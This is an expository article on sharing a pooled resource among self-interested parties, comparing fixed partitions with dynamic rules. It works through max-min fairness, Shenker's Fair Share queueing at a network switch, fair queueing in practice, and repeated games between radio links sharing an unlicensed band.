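# Dynamic sharing and fixed partition: when self-interested users of a pooled resource keep what a private share would give them

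## What a fixed split guarantees and what sharing adds

Dynamic sharing and fixed partition are two ways of dividing a resource, such as processor time, network bandwidth, cache memory or nights on a telescope, among parties who each have a claim to part of it. Under a fixed partition, each party always gets its own part, regardless of what anyone needs. Dynamic sharing is any rule that changes the amounts in response to demands, bids or use. Choosing between them is harder when the parties have different interests, as they usually do. Zahedi (2018), in *Managing Shared Resources in the Data Center Era*, observes that users who dislike the results of a shared computing system withdraw from it, or stay and misreport what they need.

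A party's entitlement is the fraction of the resource that it owns or has been promised. If three laboratories pay equally for a cluster of nine machines, each is entitled to one third, or three machines. *Dynamic Proportional Sharing* (Freeman, Zahedi and colleagues, 2018) treats entitlements as set in advance, by what each party contributed or by its priority within an organisation. A fixed partition gives each laboratory its three machines permanently, while a dynamic rule might lend all nine to one laboratory in a week when the other two have nothing to run.

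Under a fixed partition, no laboratory can affect another's three machines, and none has a reason to lie about its needs, since the allocation does not depend on them. However, a machine sits idle whenever its laboratory has no use for it.

### Where the gain comes from

Suppose that two parties own one unit each, and that in every period each of them needs either 0 or 2 units, with equal probability. A unit beyond a party's need is worth nothing to it. If the two needs are independent, four cases are equally likely:

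| Needs of the two parties | Probability | Units used under the partition | Units used from a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 and 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| 0 and 2 | 1/4 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 and 2 | 1/4 | 2 | 2 |

On average, the fixed partition puts 1 of the 2 units to use each period, and the pool puts 1.5. The pooling gain is the extra useful consumption that dynamic sharing yields over the fixed partition, here half a unit per period. All of the gain comes from the two middle rows, where one party is idle while the other is short.

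The gain from sharing depends on how often the needs coincide. Let *p* be the probability that both parties need 2 units in the same period. At least one of them needs 2 units with probability 1 − *p*, so the pool's average use is 2(1 − *p*). The partition's average use is 1 unit, whatever *p* is. If the needs are independent, *p* is 1/4 and the pool uses 1.5 units on average. If they always coincide, *p* is 1/2 and the pool uses 1 unit on average, so sharing gains nothing. If they never coincide, *p* is 0 and both units in the pool are always busy.

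Adding parties also raises the proportion of units in use, as long as their needs stay independent. With the same needs and one unit per party, about 81 per cent of units are in use in a pool of four, 88 per cent in a pool of ten and 96 per cent in a pool of a hundred, compared with 50 per cent under the partition at any size. If the needs of all hundred parties rose and fell together, the pool would also have only 50 per cent of its units in use.

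The arithmetic assumes that owners get a lent unit back the moment they want it. This is nearly true of some resources. *Delta Fair Sharing* (2026), a paper on storage systems, gives the example of a network link, which can pass from one user to another within a few microseconds, once the current packet has been sent. When taking a unit back is slow, an owner can lose by lending it, even under a rule that requires its return.

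### Dividing what is in the pool

In the last row of the table, both parties want everything, so some rule has to decide who gets what. One possible requirement is that the rule be Pareto efficient, meaning that no other allocation would make one party better off without making another worse off. The partition fails this requirement in the middle rows, where giving the idle unit to the party that needs it would help that party without hurting the other. But Pareto efficiency is a weak requirement. When both parties need 2 units, always giving both units to the same party is also Pareto efficient, even though the other party would have done better alone.

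Max-min fairness rules that out. It makes the smallest allocation as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, giving no one more than they ask for. Suppose three parties with equal entitlements share six units and ask for 1, 2 and 6. Their allocations rise together from zero, and each stops when the party has what it asked for. The first party stops at 1, the second at 2, and the third gets the remaining 3. A fixed partition would have given each party 2 units and left one idle. If entitlements are unequal, the allocations rise in proportion to them. A party that asks for its entitlement or less always gets all it asks for, because the units cannot run out before the rising allocations reach the parties' entitlements.

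The rule relies on what parties say they need, and they may not tell the truth. A rule is strategy-proof if no party ever gains by misreporting its demand or preferences. Dividing the pool in proportion to requests is not strategy-proof. If two parties each need 2 units of a 2-unit pool and each asks for 2, each gets 1. If one asks for 6 instead while the other still asks for 2, the first gets 1.5 and the second gets 0.5. Misreporting also undermines efficiency, since a rule can only be efficient relative to the reports it receives. Freeman and colleagues say there is "little value" in a mechanism that is efficient but not strategy-proof.

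Suppose both parties exaggerate, and the system accepts no request above 6. If both ask for 6, each gets 1 unit, and a party that asked for less would only shrink its own share. This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no party gains by changing its own alone. Here both parties get what they would have got by asking honestly. Equilibria can be much worse than that, and a game may have several of them, or none in which every party settles on a definite action.

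### The guarantee and the argument behind it

A sharing rule offers an isolation guarantee if every party in the pool gets at least its fixed-partition payoff, which is what it would have got from its own share alone. Zahedi and Freeman (2026), in *Credit Fairness*, call this property "sharing incentives". They regard it as a condition of the system's survival as much as of its fairness, since parties that would do better alone may leave. Their version applies to totals over time, so after any number of periods, a party's accumulated utility must be at least what its own endowment would have yielded. A partial isolation guarantee requires only a stated fraction of the fixed-partition payoff, such as half.

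Each party is guaranteed only as much as its own private share would give it, so it can receive its full guarantee and still end up far behind its neighbours.

In the two-party example, a pool run by max-min fairness on honest reports gives each party at least as much as the partition does in every row of the table. Each party gets 2 units when only it is in need and 1 when both are, which averages 0.75 per period, against 0.5 under the partition. When the parties are strategic, it may be impossible to work out what everyone will do, but there is a general argument that doesn't require this.

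Write $V_i$ for party *i*'s payoff under the fixed partition and $u_i(s_i, s_{-i})$ for its payoff when it plays strategy $s_i$ and the others play $s_{-i}$. Suppose that whatever definite strategies the others choose, party *i* has some reply, $r_i(s_{-i})$, that brings it at least $V_i$. Now take any pure Nash equilibrium $s^*$, that is, one in which nobody randomises. Party *i* cannot gain by switching to any other strategy, and the reply is one of the strategies it could switch to. Therefore

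$$u_i(s_i^*, s_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; u_i(r_i(s_{-i}^*), s_{-i}^*) \;\ge\; V_i .$$

This proof does not require calculating the equilibrium, and it holds at every pure equilibrium if there are several. Only party *i* has to choose well. If the others choose badly but keep their choices fixed, and party *i* does the best it can against them, it still gets at least $V_i$. The proof does not show that an equilibrium exists, which requires a separate proof.

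Game theorists have long used the same reasoning to guarantee a different minimum payoff. Fudenberg and Maskin (1990), in *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games*, define a player's reservation value as the lowest payoff the other players can force on it when it responds as well as possible. Every equilibrium gives the player at least that much, whether the players meet once or repeatedly, because the player can always choose its best response to what the others are doing in each period. This implies an isolation guarantee if the reservation value is at least as high as the partition payoff, and whether it is depends on the sharing rule.

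### Three strengths of guarantee

Authors use "guarantee" and "protection" for claims that differ considerably in what a party must know and what it must assume about the other parties.

The strongest guarantee is a fixed-strategy guarantee, in which the party has one strategy, chosen in advance, that secures its partition payoff whatever the others do. Max-min fairness applied separately in each period provides this, because a party that always asks for exactly its entitlement gets that amount regardless of the other requests. If the rule is also strategy-proof, truthful reporting does at least as well, so the party doesn't need to think about strategy. Under some rules, however, the safe strategy is to misreport. Under the proportional rule with a ceiling of 6, a party in need secures its 1 unit by always asking for 6, but may get only half a unit if it reports honestly.

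A reply guarantee is weaker than a fixed-strategy guarantee. Whatever the others do, the party has an answer that matches its partition payoff, but that answer may depend on what they do. *Network Slicing Games* (Caballero, Banchs and colleagues, 2016) proves a reply guarantee for mobile operators that spread a fixed budget over many cells. The paper describes the guarantee as holding "irrespective of how the other slices behave", which could be mistaken for a fixed-strategy guarantee, but in the lemma the matching choice is "possibly dependent" on what the others have chosen. To make that choice, the operator needs to see only the total load at each cell.

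An equilibrium guarantee is the weakest kind, because it ensures that parties get at least their partition payoff only when everyone's strategies are in equilibrium. For example, one party on a network might be able to send so much junk traffic that nobody, including itself, gets anything through. If flooding the network is always worse for that party than behaving normally, it is not part of any equilibrium, and every equilibrium may give everyone at least the partition payoff. But if the party floods the network anyway, through malice or a software fault, the others can do nothing to recover what they had under the partition.

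A party can have a good reply to everything the others might do and still lack a good strategy. Suppose two laboratories jointly own two identical machines. Under the fixed partition, each has one machine and finishes one job a day. Under sharing, each laboratory can send its daily job to either machine, but two jobs sent to the same machine both crash. A laboratory that can see where the other's job is going takes the empty machine and finishes its own job, so the reply guarantee holds. But a laboratory that has to commit first has no safe choice, because the other may pick the same machine. The most it can guarantee is half a job a day on average, by tossing a coin to choose a machine.

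The same example shows how the protection argument fails once parties randomise. In each of the two pure equilibria, the laboratories use different machines and each finishes its full job a day. There is also a mixed equilibrium, in which each laboratory tosses a coin to choose its machine. Neither can gain by changing its own behaviour, since both machines are equally good against a coin toss, but each finishes only half a job a day on average. To be sure of its full job, a laboratory would have to know how the other's coin had landed and use the other machine. *Blackwell Equilibria in Repeated Games* (Cavounidis, Ghosh and colleagues, 2022) gives a game with the same feature, in which a player can get at least 1 against any definite action of its opponent, but only 1/2 against an opponent that mixes two actions equally.

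UBC's lecture notes *Mixed Strategies; Maxmin* (2008) call the most that a player can secure with a strategy fixed in advance its "safety level". For games with two parties and finitely many actions, John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that this level, with randomising allowed, equals the lowest payoff to which a randomising opponent can hold a player that responds optimally. So if a party had a matching reply to every *mixture* of the other's actions, it would also have a single randomised strategy that secured its partition payoff on average. In these games, the reply guarantee differs from the fixed-strategy guarantee because the replies cover only behaviour that isn't randomised.

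Playing an equilibrium strategy may not be safe, even when the equilibrium payoff is high. Tennenholtz (2002), in *Competitive Safety Analysis*, studies two players who each send a message over a fast or a slow line and get half the line's value if they both choose the same one. If the fast line is worth 10 and the slow line 6, each player in the mixed equilibrium takes the fast line with probability 7/8 and averages 5.625. A player that takes the fast line with probability 3/8 is guaranteed the same average whatever the other does. A player that keeps to the equilibrium strategy averages only 5.125 if the other always takes the fast line. For a version with many players, Tennenholtz finds a strategy that guarantees 8/9 of the equilibrium payoff without relying on anyone else's rationality.

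A fixed-strategy guarantee holds on every day of play, even if play never settles. If both laboratories begin on the first machine and each makes the best response to what the other did the day before, both move to the second machine and collide again. As long as they move at the same time, they keep colliding and neither finishes a job. If they take turns to move, a single switch ends the collisions. Taking turns does not always suffice in larger games. Caballero and colleagues prove that their operators reach an equilibrium this way for some utility functions, rely on simulations for others, and note that convergence is not assured with linear utilities.

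## A shared queue at a network switch

A network switch receives packets of data from many users and sends them on over one outgoing line. When packets arrive faster than the line can carry them, they wait in a queue, and the switch's scheduling rule determines whose packets wait longest. Shenker, in *Making Greed Work in Networks* (1995), studies what happens when each user sends at whatever rate suits it best and the designer controls only the switch. He finds that the usual rule of first come, first served does not protect users from each other. Under another rule, Fair Share, each user does better than it would with a private line.

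### The model

The line carries one packet per unit of time on average, with exponential transmission times. There are $N$ users, and user *i* sends packets at random moments (a Poisson process) at an average rate $r_i$ that it chooses. Each user cares about its rate and about $c_i$, the average number of its own packets at the switch. The average delay of its packets is $c_i/r_i$. Every user prefers a higher $r_i$ and a lower $c_i$, but users may weigh the two differently. Someone moving a large file may put up with a long queue, while someone making a call would rather send less and wait less.

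As long as the switch never leaves the line idle while packets are waiting, a standard formula gives the total queue:

$$\sum_i c_i = g\Big(\sum_i r_i\Big), \qquad g(x) = \frac{x}{1-x}.$$

If the users' rates add up to 0.5, the switch holds one packet on average. At 0.9 it holds nine, and at 0.99 it holds ninety-nine. A scheduling rule can only divide this total among the users, not reduce it.

Under first come, first served, everyone's packets wait equally long on average, so each user's part of the queue is proportional to its rate:

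$$c_i = \frac{r_i}{1 - \sum_j r_j}.$$

The denominator is the same for everybody, so one heavy sender lengthens everybody's queue.

### Building Fair Share from priority classes

Fair Share sorts packets into priority classes. Suppose four users send at rates 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.40. The switch puts all of user 1's packets in the top class, A, with an equal flow of packets from each of the others. It puts the rest of user 2's packets in class B, with an equal flow from each of users 3 and 4, and continues until every packet has a class.

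| User | Rate | Class A | Class B | Class C | Class D | Queue under Fair Share | Queue under first come, first served |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – | – | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.05 | – | – | 0.16 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | – | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2.28 | 1.60 |

A packet in a higher class interrupts any lower-class packet on the line, so the other classes do not affect class A's queue. Class A has a total rate of 0.20 and a queue of *g*(0.20) = 0.25, split equally among the four users. Classes A and B together have a rate of 0.35 and a queue of 0.54, so class B adds 0.29, split equally among users 2, 3 and 4. Class C adds 0.68, split between users 3 and 4, and class D adds 1.78, all of it due to user 4.

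In general, number the users from the lightest sender to the heaviest, and let $s_k = r_1 + \dots + r_{k-1} + (N-k+1)\,r_k$ be the combined rate of the top *k* classes. Starting from $C_0 = 0$ and $s_0 = 0$, the queues are

$$C_k = C_{k-1} + \frac{g(s_k) - g(s_{k-1})}{N-k+1}.$$

Economists know the same formula as a way to divide costs. In *Serial Cost Sharing* (Moulin and Shenker, 1992), the parties share the cost of producing a good, and the one with the smallest demand pays an equal share of what production would cost if everyone demanded that same amount. At the switch, the total queue corresponds to the total production cost.

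Suppose user 4 raises its rate from 0.40 to 0.64, so that the line is busy 99 per cent of the time. Under first come, first served, user 1's queue grows from 0.2 packets to 5, and user 3's from 0.8 to 20. Under Fair Share, the queues of users 1, 2 and 3 do not change, and user 4's queue grows from about 2 packets to about 98.

### A bound better than a private line

Fair Share limits a user's queue whatever the others send. As long as $N r_i$ is below 1,

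$$c_i \le \frac{r_i}{1 - N r_i}.$$

The right-hand side is what the user's queue would be if all *N* users sent at that user's rate. Shenker calls a rule "protective" if it satisfies this bound. No rule that treats users alike can guarantee a shorter queue, because if the others do send at that rate, all users have equal shares of the total queue.

How this compares with a fixed partition is not among Shenker's theorems, but it can be derived from the same queue formula. Under the partition, each user has a private line of capacity 1/*N*. A user that sends at rate $r_i$ keeps that line busy a fraction $N r_i$ of the time, so its average queue is

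$$\frac{N r_i}{1 - N r_i},$$

which is *N* times the protective bound. When all *N* users send at the same rate, the shared line is exactly as busy as each private line would be, so the shared queue is as long as each private queue. But only one packet in *N* in the shared queue belongs to any given user.

Fair Share therefore provides a fixed-strategy guarantee. A user can send at the rate it would have chosen for its private line, and its queue will be at most 1/*N* as long as on that line, even if the other users flood the switch.

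An example with two users shows how much this can matter. Suppose each user's utility is $r_i - \gamma_i c_i$, with $\gamma_1 = 0.1$ and $\gamma_2 = 0.001$. User 1 would give up 0.1 units of rate to have one fewer packet in its queue, while user 2 would give up only 0.001.

With a private line of capacity 1/2, user 1 maximises $r - 0.1 \cdot 2r/(1-2r)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $(1-2r)^2 = 0.2$, so the user sends at a rate of about 0.276 and gets a utility of about 0.153.

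Under first come, first served, user 2 keeps raising its rate until only about 0.032 of the line's capacity is left. If user 1 sent anything, it would lose more than three times as much from its queue as it gained from the extra rate. So it sends nothing and gets nothing, and this is the only equilibrium. User 1 has no reply to user 2's rate that would give it 0.153, so the rule does not provide even a reply guarantee.

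Under Fair Share, user 1's queue is $r_1/(1-2r_1)$ as long as user 2 sends at least as much. User 1's best rate now solves $(1-2r)^2 = 0.1$, which gives a rate of about 0.342 and a payoff of about 0.234. User 2 then sends enough to bring the total rate to the same level as before, but nearly all of the resulting queue is its own.

| | Fixed split | First come, first served | Fair Share |
|---|---|---|---|
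| User 1: rate | 0.276 | 0 | 0.342 |
| User 1: queue | 1.24 | 0 | 1.08 |
| User 1: utility | 0.153 | 0 | 0.234 |
| User 2: rate | 0.478 | 0.968 | 0.626 |
| User 2: queue | 21.4 | 30.6 | 29.5 |
| User 2: utility | 0.456 | 0.938 | 0.597 |

Both users do better under Fair Share than under the fixed split. User 1 can also count on its 0.234 even if user 2 acts irrationally, because the protective bound guarantees it at a rate of 0.342.

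### Why no other rule does this

Shenker proves that Fair Share is the only protective rule within a certain class. The rules in this class treat users alike, never leave the line idle while packets wait, and respond smoothly to changes in rates. They are also monotonic, meaning that when a user sends more, its own queue grows and nobody else's shrinks. A further technical condition is that if a small change in user *j*'s rate doesn't affect user *i*'s queue, it still doesn't when *i* sends less or the others send more. The class includes first come, first served and many other familiar rules. Shenker had found no protective rule outside the class, but he did not prove that none exists.

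The theorem requires a rule to be protective "in all subsystems", meaning that the corresponding bound must also hold among any group of users while the rest keep their rates constant. This reduces the proof to pairs of users. Suppose two users send at the same rate, and one then sends more. The other's queue cannot shrink, because the rule is monotonic, and it cannot grow, because the rule is protective. So a user's queue cannot depend on how far the heavier senders exceed its own rate. The lightest sender's queue must then be $g(N r_1)/N$, the queue it would have if everyone sent at its rate, $r_1$. Repeating the argument for the next lightest sender, and so on upwards, gives the Fair Share formula.

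However, Fair Share does not make the outcome Pareto efficient. In the example, suppose user 1 sent 0.01 less and user 2 sent 0.01 more. The total queue would not change, and the switch could shift 0.11 packets of it from user 1 to user 2. User 1 would gain 0.001 and user 2 would gain almost 0.01. The users do not make this change themselves, because under Fair Share neither can gain by changing only its own rate.

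Shenker proves that no other rule in the class makes every equilibrium Pareto efficient either. Efficiency requires each user to weigh extra rate against the increase it causes in the total queue, but a selfish user considers only the increase in its own. For the two to agree at all rates, each user's own queue would have to grow by the full amount that user adds to the total. With two users, the total queue would then be a sum of two parts, one depending only on $r_1$ and the other only on $r_2$. The total queue doesn't split this way, because a packet from user 1 adds more to it when user 2 is sending a lot.

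The Fair Share equilibrium is efficient, however, if all users have the same utility function. Shenker also cites an earlier construction of his in which every equilibrium is efficient, but it sometimes requires the switch to leave the line idle while packets wait.

In the two-user example, the users' utilities add up to 0.938 under first come, first served, 0.831 under Fair Share and 0.609 under the fixed split. The 0.938 is the highest total possible, and it comes from giving the whole line to the user who minds queueing least. The utilities can be added here because both are in units of rate, but the sum has no meaning in Shenker's model, which treats utilities only as rankings.

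With more users, Fair Share can also produce a higher total than first come, first served. Mosk-Aoyama and Roughgarden, in *Worst-Case Efficiency Analysis of Queueing Disciplines* (2009), calculate the price of anarchy for both rules, which is the share of the best possible total achieved in the worst equilibrium. They assume that the total cost is the square of total demand. With two users, the share is 80 per cent under first come, first served and 75 per cent under Fair Share. From four users on, Fair Share has the better worst case. Its share is 47 per cent against 31 with ten users, and 35 per cent against 9 with forty. The cost of delay in a real queue rises much more steeply near full capacity than a squared cost does, so these percentages do not apply directly to the switch.

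### Reaching the equilibrium

Moulin and Shenker prove that Fair Share always has exactly one Nash equilibrium and that no group of users can gain by deviating from it together. They also prove that no other smooth way of sharing the cost has a unique equilibrium for all preferences.

Users do not need to know each other's preferences to reach the equilibrium. Under Fair Share, a user's queue depends only on its own rate and the rates of those who send less, so the lightest sender can settle on its best rate without regard to the others. Once it has settled, the next lightest can settle too, and so on. Shenker shows that the users converge under any learning procedure that eventually drops a rate once some other rate is certain to do better. A user also gains nothing by committing to a rate and waiting for the others to adjust, as a patient user can under some other rules, because the best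 rate to commit to is the equilibrium rate.

Under first come, first served, each user's best rate depends on the rates the others choose. If the line looks free, all users raise their rates together, find it congested, and then all cut back. With more than two users, these corrections can get larger from one round to the next.

### From the model to real switches

To apply Fair Share exactly, a switch would have to know every user's average rate and interrupt packets halfway through sending them. Demers, Keshav and Shenker (1989), in *Analysis and Simulation of a Fair Queueing Algorithm*, had already described a practical method, fair queueing, that requires neither. It starts from an imaginary switch that goes round all the users with packets waiting and sends one bit from each in turn. Let $R(t)$ be the number of rounds this switch has completed by time *t*. If a user's packet of size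 *P* arrives at time *t*, and the user's previous packet finishes in round $F_{\text{prev}}$, the new packet finishes in round

$$F = \max\big(F_{\text{prev}},\, R(t)\big) + P.$$

The real switch sends whole packets, always choosing the one with the smallest *F*. Suppose a file transfer has three 1,000-bit packets waiting, with finishing rounds 1,000, 2,000 and 3,000. If another user's 40-bit packet arrives in round 500, its finishing round is 540, so the switch sends it as soon as it finishes the packet already on the line. Counting bits also corrects a fault in John Nagle's earlier proposal, in which the switch took one packet from each source in turn and so gave more of the line to sources with long packets.

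Demers and colleagues simulated a file transfer and an interactive session that shared a switch with a faulty source sending at twice the line's speed. Under first come, first served, the other two got almost no data through. Under fair queueing, both got their fair share. The faulty source got much less than its own share, because the method counted even dropped packets against it.

Parekh and Gallager (1993), in *A Generalized Processor Sharing Approach to Flow Control in Integrated Services Networks*, extend the idea to unequal entitlements. Under generalized processor sharing, each user has a weight $\phi_i$, and users with packets waiting divide the line in proportion to their weights. On a line of speed *r*, a user with traffic waiting therefore always gets a rate of at least

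$$g_i = \frac{\phi_i}{\sum_j \phi_j}\, r,$$

and more when others are idle. Like the bit-by-bit switch, this is an ideal that treats traffic as infinitely divisible. Parekh and Gallager prove that the packet version finishes each packet at most one maximum-size packet later than the ideal would. For packets of up to 1,500 bytes on a line of 100 megabits per second, that is 0.12 milliseconds.

In Shenker's model, fair queueing gives a weaker guarantee than Fair Share. If user 2 always has packets waiting, user 1 gets half the line whenever it has something to send, as it would with a private line of half the capacity. In the example, user 1 would then get 0.153, as under the fixed split, instead of 0.234. Fair queueing gives unused capacity to other users, but a user gets only its own partition when the others flood the switch. Shenker says that the two methods share an intuition but does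 not claim that they are mathematically related.

Several Linux distributions now turn on a version of fair queueing by default. *The Flow Queue CoDel Packet Scheduler and Active Queue Management Algorithm* (Hoeiland-Joergensen, McKenney and colleagues, 2018) describes this version, which sorts connections into 1,024 queues and takes a limited number of bytes from each in turn. But most network devices still use a plain queue that discards new packets when it is full, according to *Centrality-Based Deployment of Queue Policies in Acyclic Multipath Routing Networks* (2026).

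Garcia, Sundberg and Brunstrom (2026), in *Characterizing the Configuration of Starlink Queuing*, found that the satellite service Starlink puts all of a customer's connections in one queue. They started ten connections that used Cubic, a common method of adjusting the sending rate, and after 30 seconds added ten that used the more aggressive BBR. The BBR connections took much more of the capacity than the Cubic ones. All twenty connections belonged to the same customer, so the test does not show that one customer can crowd out another.

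### What the model leaves out

Shenker assumes that the switch can identify the users. In practice, a switch receives only packets, and Demers and colleagues found a drawback in every way of grouping them. If each program on a computer counts as a user, people can get more capacity by running more programs. If each pair of sender and receiver counts, a malicious sender can take up the line by sending to many receivers. In *Principles for Internet Congestion Management*, Brown, Gran Alcoz and colleagues (2024) argue that single connections are not entitled to capacity at all, since customers and network operators pay for access and not by the connection. They propose deriving the weights from those access contracts.

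The model also has only one switch. Packets leaving it do not follow the random arrival pattern that the formulas assume, so the formulas do not apply exactly at the next switch. Shenker says most of his results extend to a network if one ignores this, but his definition of fairness stops making sense when users take different routes. Brown and colleagues tested their scheme on 18,723 randomly generated networks. About 2 per cent had more than one equilibrium, and in about 3 per cent some sender could gain by committing to a rate first. They found neither problem in 2,897 networks sampled from data on how real Internet operators connect.

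Protecting traffic at one switch does not protect it from congestion at another. *Extending Low Latency Service Across the Internet* (2026) describes a test of a low-delay service that separates its traffic from ordinary traffic on the receiver's access link. When the experimenters added a single first-come-first-served bottleneck earlier on the path, the low-delay traffic lost its protection, and video streams repeatedly stopped to reload.

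Users in the model send at a steady average rate forever, so the question of whether past use should count against them does not arise. It does arise in an example from Parekh and Gallager, where two users have equal claims to a line and one has it to itself for 900 seconds before the other starts sending. Under an alternative called Virtual Clock, the switch would then send all 450 of the newcomer's packets before any more from the first user. Under the packet version of generalized processor sharing, the two users take turns from then on. Parekh and Gallager prefer this because the first user had taken nothing that the other wanted at the time.

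## Two radio links in one band with no one enforcing shares

An unlicensed radio band, such as those Wi-Fi uses, has no control point like a switch, which can protect its users because every packet must pass through it. According to a draft report by the US advisory committee CSMAC (2010), users of these bands "must accept any interference caused by other radios on the band". Etkin, Parekh and Tse (2007), in *Spectrum Sharing for Unlicensed Bands*, study how selfish radio systems behave in such bands. As in a first-come-first-served queue, a system can end up with much less than a private share would give it. But radio systems often stay near each other for a long time, so the threat of retaliation can sometimes replace an enforcer.

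### The game

A link is a transmitter and its receiver. Each link has limited power and decides only how to spread it over the band. Its receiver cannot decode the other link's signal, so that signal acts as extra noise.

Suppose two links share a band of width 1 with a total noise power of 1, and each has 100 units of power. The cross-gain *h* measures how strongly each link's signal reaches the other's receiver, compared with its own. If the links put power densities $p_1(f)$ and $p_2(f)$ at frequency *f*, link 1's data rate is

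$$R_1 = \int_0^1 \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{p_1(f)}{1 + h\,p_2(f)}\right) df,$$

in bits per second per hertz of the band.

A fixed partition gives each link half the band. Each link concentrates its 100 units there, at a density of 200, and meets no interference, so its rate is ½ log₂(201), or 3.83. If both links spread their power evenly over the whole band instead, each gets

$$\log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{100}{1 + 100h}\right).$$

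At *h* = 0.001, the rate is 6.52, which is 70 per cent more than under the partition. The gain comes from both links using the same frequencies at once, which works because they barely interfere with each other. None of it comes from idle periods, since both links transmit all the time. At *h* = 0.5, the links interfere strongly, and the rate falls to 1.57.

Laufer, Leshem and Messer, in *Game theoretic aspects of distributed spectral coordination with application to DSL networks*, analyse the same game for telephone lines that interfere with each other in a shared cable. By their formula, the break-even cross-gain in this example is (√201 − 1)/200, or about 0.066. Both links do better by spreading across the whole band when the cross-gain is below this value, and by taking half the band each when it is above.

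### Why the half-band split does not last

At *h* = 0.5, suppose link 2 keeps to its half and link 1 moves 25 of its 100 units into that half. In its own half, link 1 now has a density of 150 and a rate of ½ log₂(151), or 3.62. In the other half, it has a density of 50 against noise plus interference of 101, which adds 0.29. Its total rises by 0.08, from 3.83 to 3.91. Link 2 now receives interference of 25 throughout its half, and its rate falls by 2.27, from 3.83 to about 1.56.

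Moving 25 units is the best link 1 can do. Link 1 gains by moving power as long as the combined density of signal, noise and interference is lower where the power goes than where it comes from. Moving 25 units brings the two levels from 201 and 101 to 151 each. Engineers call this water-filling because the power settles like water over an uneven floor.

Link 2 can respond by moving 37.5 units into link 1's half. That brings link 2 back up to 1.76 and cuts link 1 to about 1.56, so link 1 is already worse off than before it cheated. If the links keep taking turns to respond, the amount each puts in the other's half rises from 25 to 37.5, then 43.75, and on towards 50. At 50, both spread evenly and each gets 1.57.

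Even spreading is always an equilibrium, because a link that faces the same interference everywhere has no reason to favour any frequency. Etkin and colleagues prove that it is the only equilibrium if the cross-gains at each receiver add up to less than its direct gain, which for these two links means that *h* is below 1. The sequence above suggests why. If one link's power density departs from an even spread by at most some amount, the other's best response departs by at most *h* times that amount. In an equilibrium each link responds to the other, so when *h* is below 1 both departures must be zero. Randomising adds no equilibria, because a link always does better by using the average of its random allocations.

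When *h* is 1 or more, the half-band split is also an equilibrium, because the interference in the other link's half is at least 200 and a link gains nothing by moving power there. The links still need to agree on who takes which half, but neither has a reason to break the agreement. The difficult cases are therefore those with intermediate interference, which is strong enough to make spreading wasteful but too weak to deter a link from using its neighbour's half.

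### How little a link can be sure of

A link that spreads its power evenly gets at least the rate from the formula above, whatever the other link does. The other link has only 100 units of power, and it does the most harm by spreading them evenly too. Concentrating them would lower the first link's rate at some frequencies but raise it by more at the others.

This fixed strategy guarantees a link some payoff, but not always as much as a partition would. When *h* is at most 0.066, the guaranteed payoff is at least 3.83, which is what half the band would provide, so sharing without an enforcer is safe as well as productive. At *h* = 0.5, the guaranteed payoff is only 41 per cent of 3.83.

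Spreading over the whole band compares worse with splitting it as power grows. Etkin and colleagues take a cross-gain of 1/4 and let both links' power grow. If both links spread, neither link's rate exceeds log₂(5), or about 2.32, because the interference grows along with the signal. If each takes half the band, every fourfold increase in power adds about 1 to each link's rate, without limit. So no fixed fraction of the partition payoff, however small, is guaranteed at every power level.

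### Repeated play in place of an enforcer

Suppose the links play this game in every period, with no known end, and both adopt a trigger strategy. Each keeps to its half of the band until either link violates the split, after which both spread their power over the whole band forever. The threat is credible because spreading is each link's best response once the other is spreading.

Whether the threat works depends on how much the links care about the future. Let δ be the value of a unit of data rate in the next period compared with one now. Write *S* for the rate under the split, *C* for the rate from the best cheat and *F* for the rate when both spread. A link that cheats gets *C* once and *F* from then on, so it keeps to the split if

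$$S \ge (1-\delta)\,C + \delta F, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \delta \ge \frac{C-S}{C-F}.$$

| Cross-gain *h* | Half the band each (*S*) | Both spread (*F*) | Best cheat (*C*) | Rate of the cheated link | Lowest δ that sustains the split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 3.83 | 6.52 | 6.53 | 3.76 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.83 | 3.33 | 4.60 | 2.20 | 0.61 |
| 0.25 | 3.83 | 2.28 | 4.14 | 1.74 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 3.83 | 1.57 | 3.91 | 1.56 | 0.04 |

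At *h* = 0.5, almost any concern for the future is enough to deter cheating. At *h* = 0.1, a link gains more by cheating and loses less from retaliation, so the links have to be much more patient. In the top row, both links prefer spreading, so the threat is useless but also unnecessary.

More generally, Etkin and colleagues show that sufficiently patient links can sustain any feasible set of rates in which each gets more than it would if all of them spread their power across the whole band. They also prove that no equilibrium gives a link less than that, with or without repetition. At *h* = 0.5, a convention that gave one link only 18 per cent of the band would also be stable, since that link's rate would be 1.64, compared with 1.57 if both spread. Because repeated play can sustain many divisions besides the equal split, a standard or a regulator has to specify one, though nobody has to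 enforce it.

In this example, the reward for good behaviour is just the fixed partition. Teng, Guo and Honig (2014) also start from a static division in their repeated-game model of mobile operators in an unlicensed band.

### When the threat is too weak

The threat of retaliation can sustain a split of the band only if retaliation would leave the other link worse off than the split does. Etkin and colleagues describe a strong link with 10 units of power and a weak one with 1 unit, where each signal reaches the other's receiver at 1.1 times its direct strength. With half the band each, the strong link would get a data rate of 2.20 and the weak one 0.79. If both spread their power across the whole band, the strong link gets 2.53 and the weak one 0.12. The strong link does better in that case than under an equal split, so the weak link has no threat that can sustain an equal split. The strong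 link needs at least 61 per cent of the band to do as well as it does when both spread, which leaves the weak link with a rate of at most 0.71.

Suppose the weak transmitter moves close to the strong link's receiver, so that its signal arrives there at ten times its direct strength, and the cross-gain in the other direction falls to 0.5. If both spread, the strong link now gets only 0.93. The equal split becomes sustainable because the weak link, with no more power than before, can now harm the strong link by spreading.

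The links could also negotiate. Leshem and Zehavi (2009), in *Game theory and the frequency selective interference channel*, apply John Nash's bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without an agreement. If both links would otherwise spread, this solution gives the strong link in the first case about 83 per cent of the band. The weak link gets a rate of 0.47, four times what it would get without an agreement but well below the 0.79 it would get from an enforced equal split.

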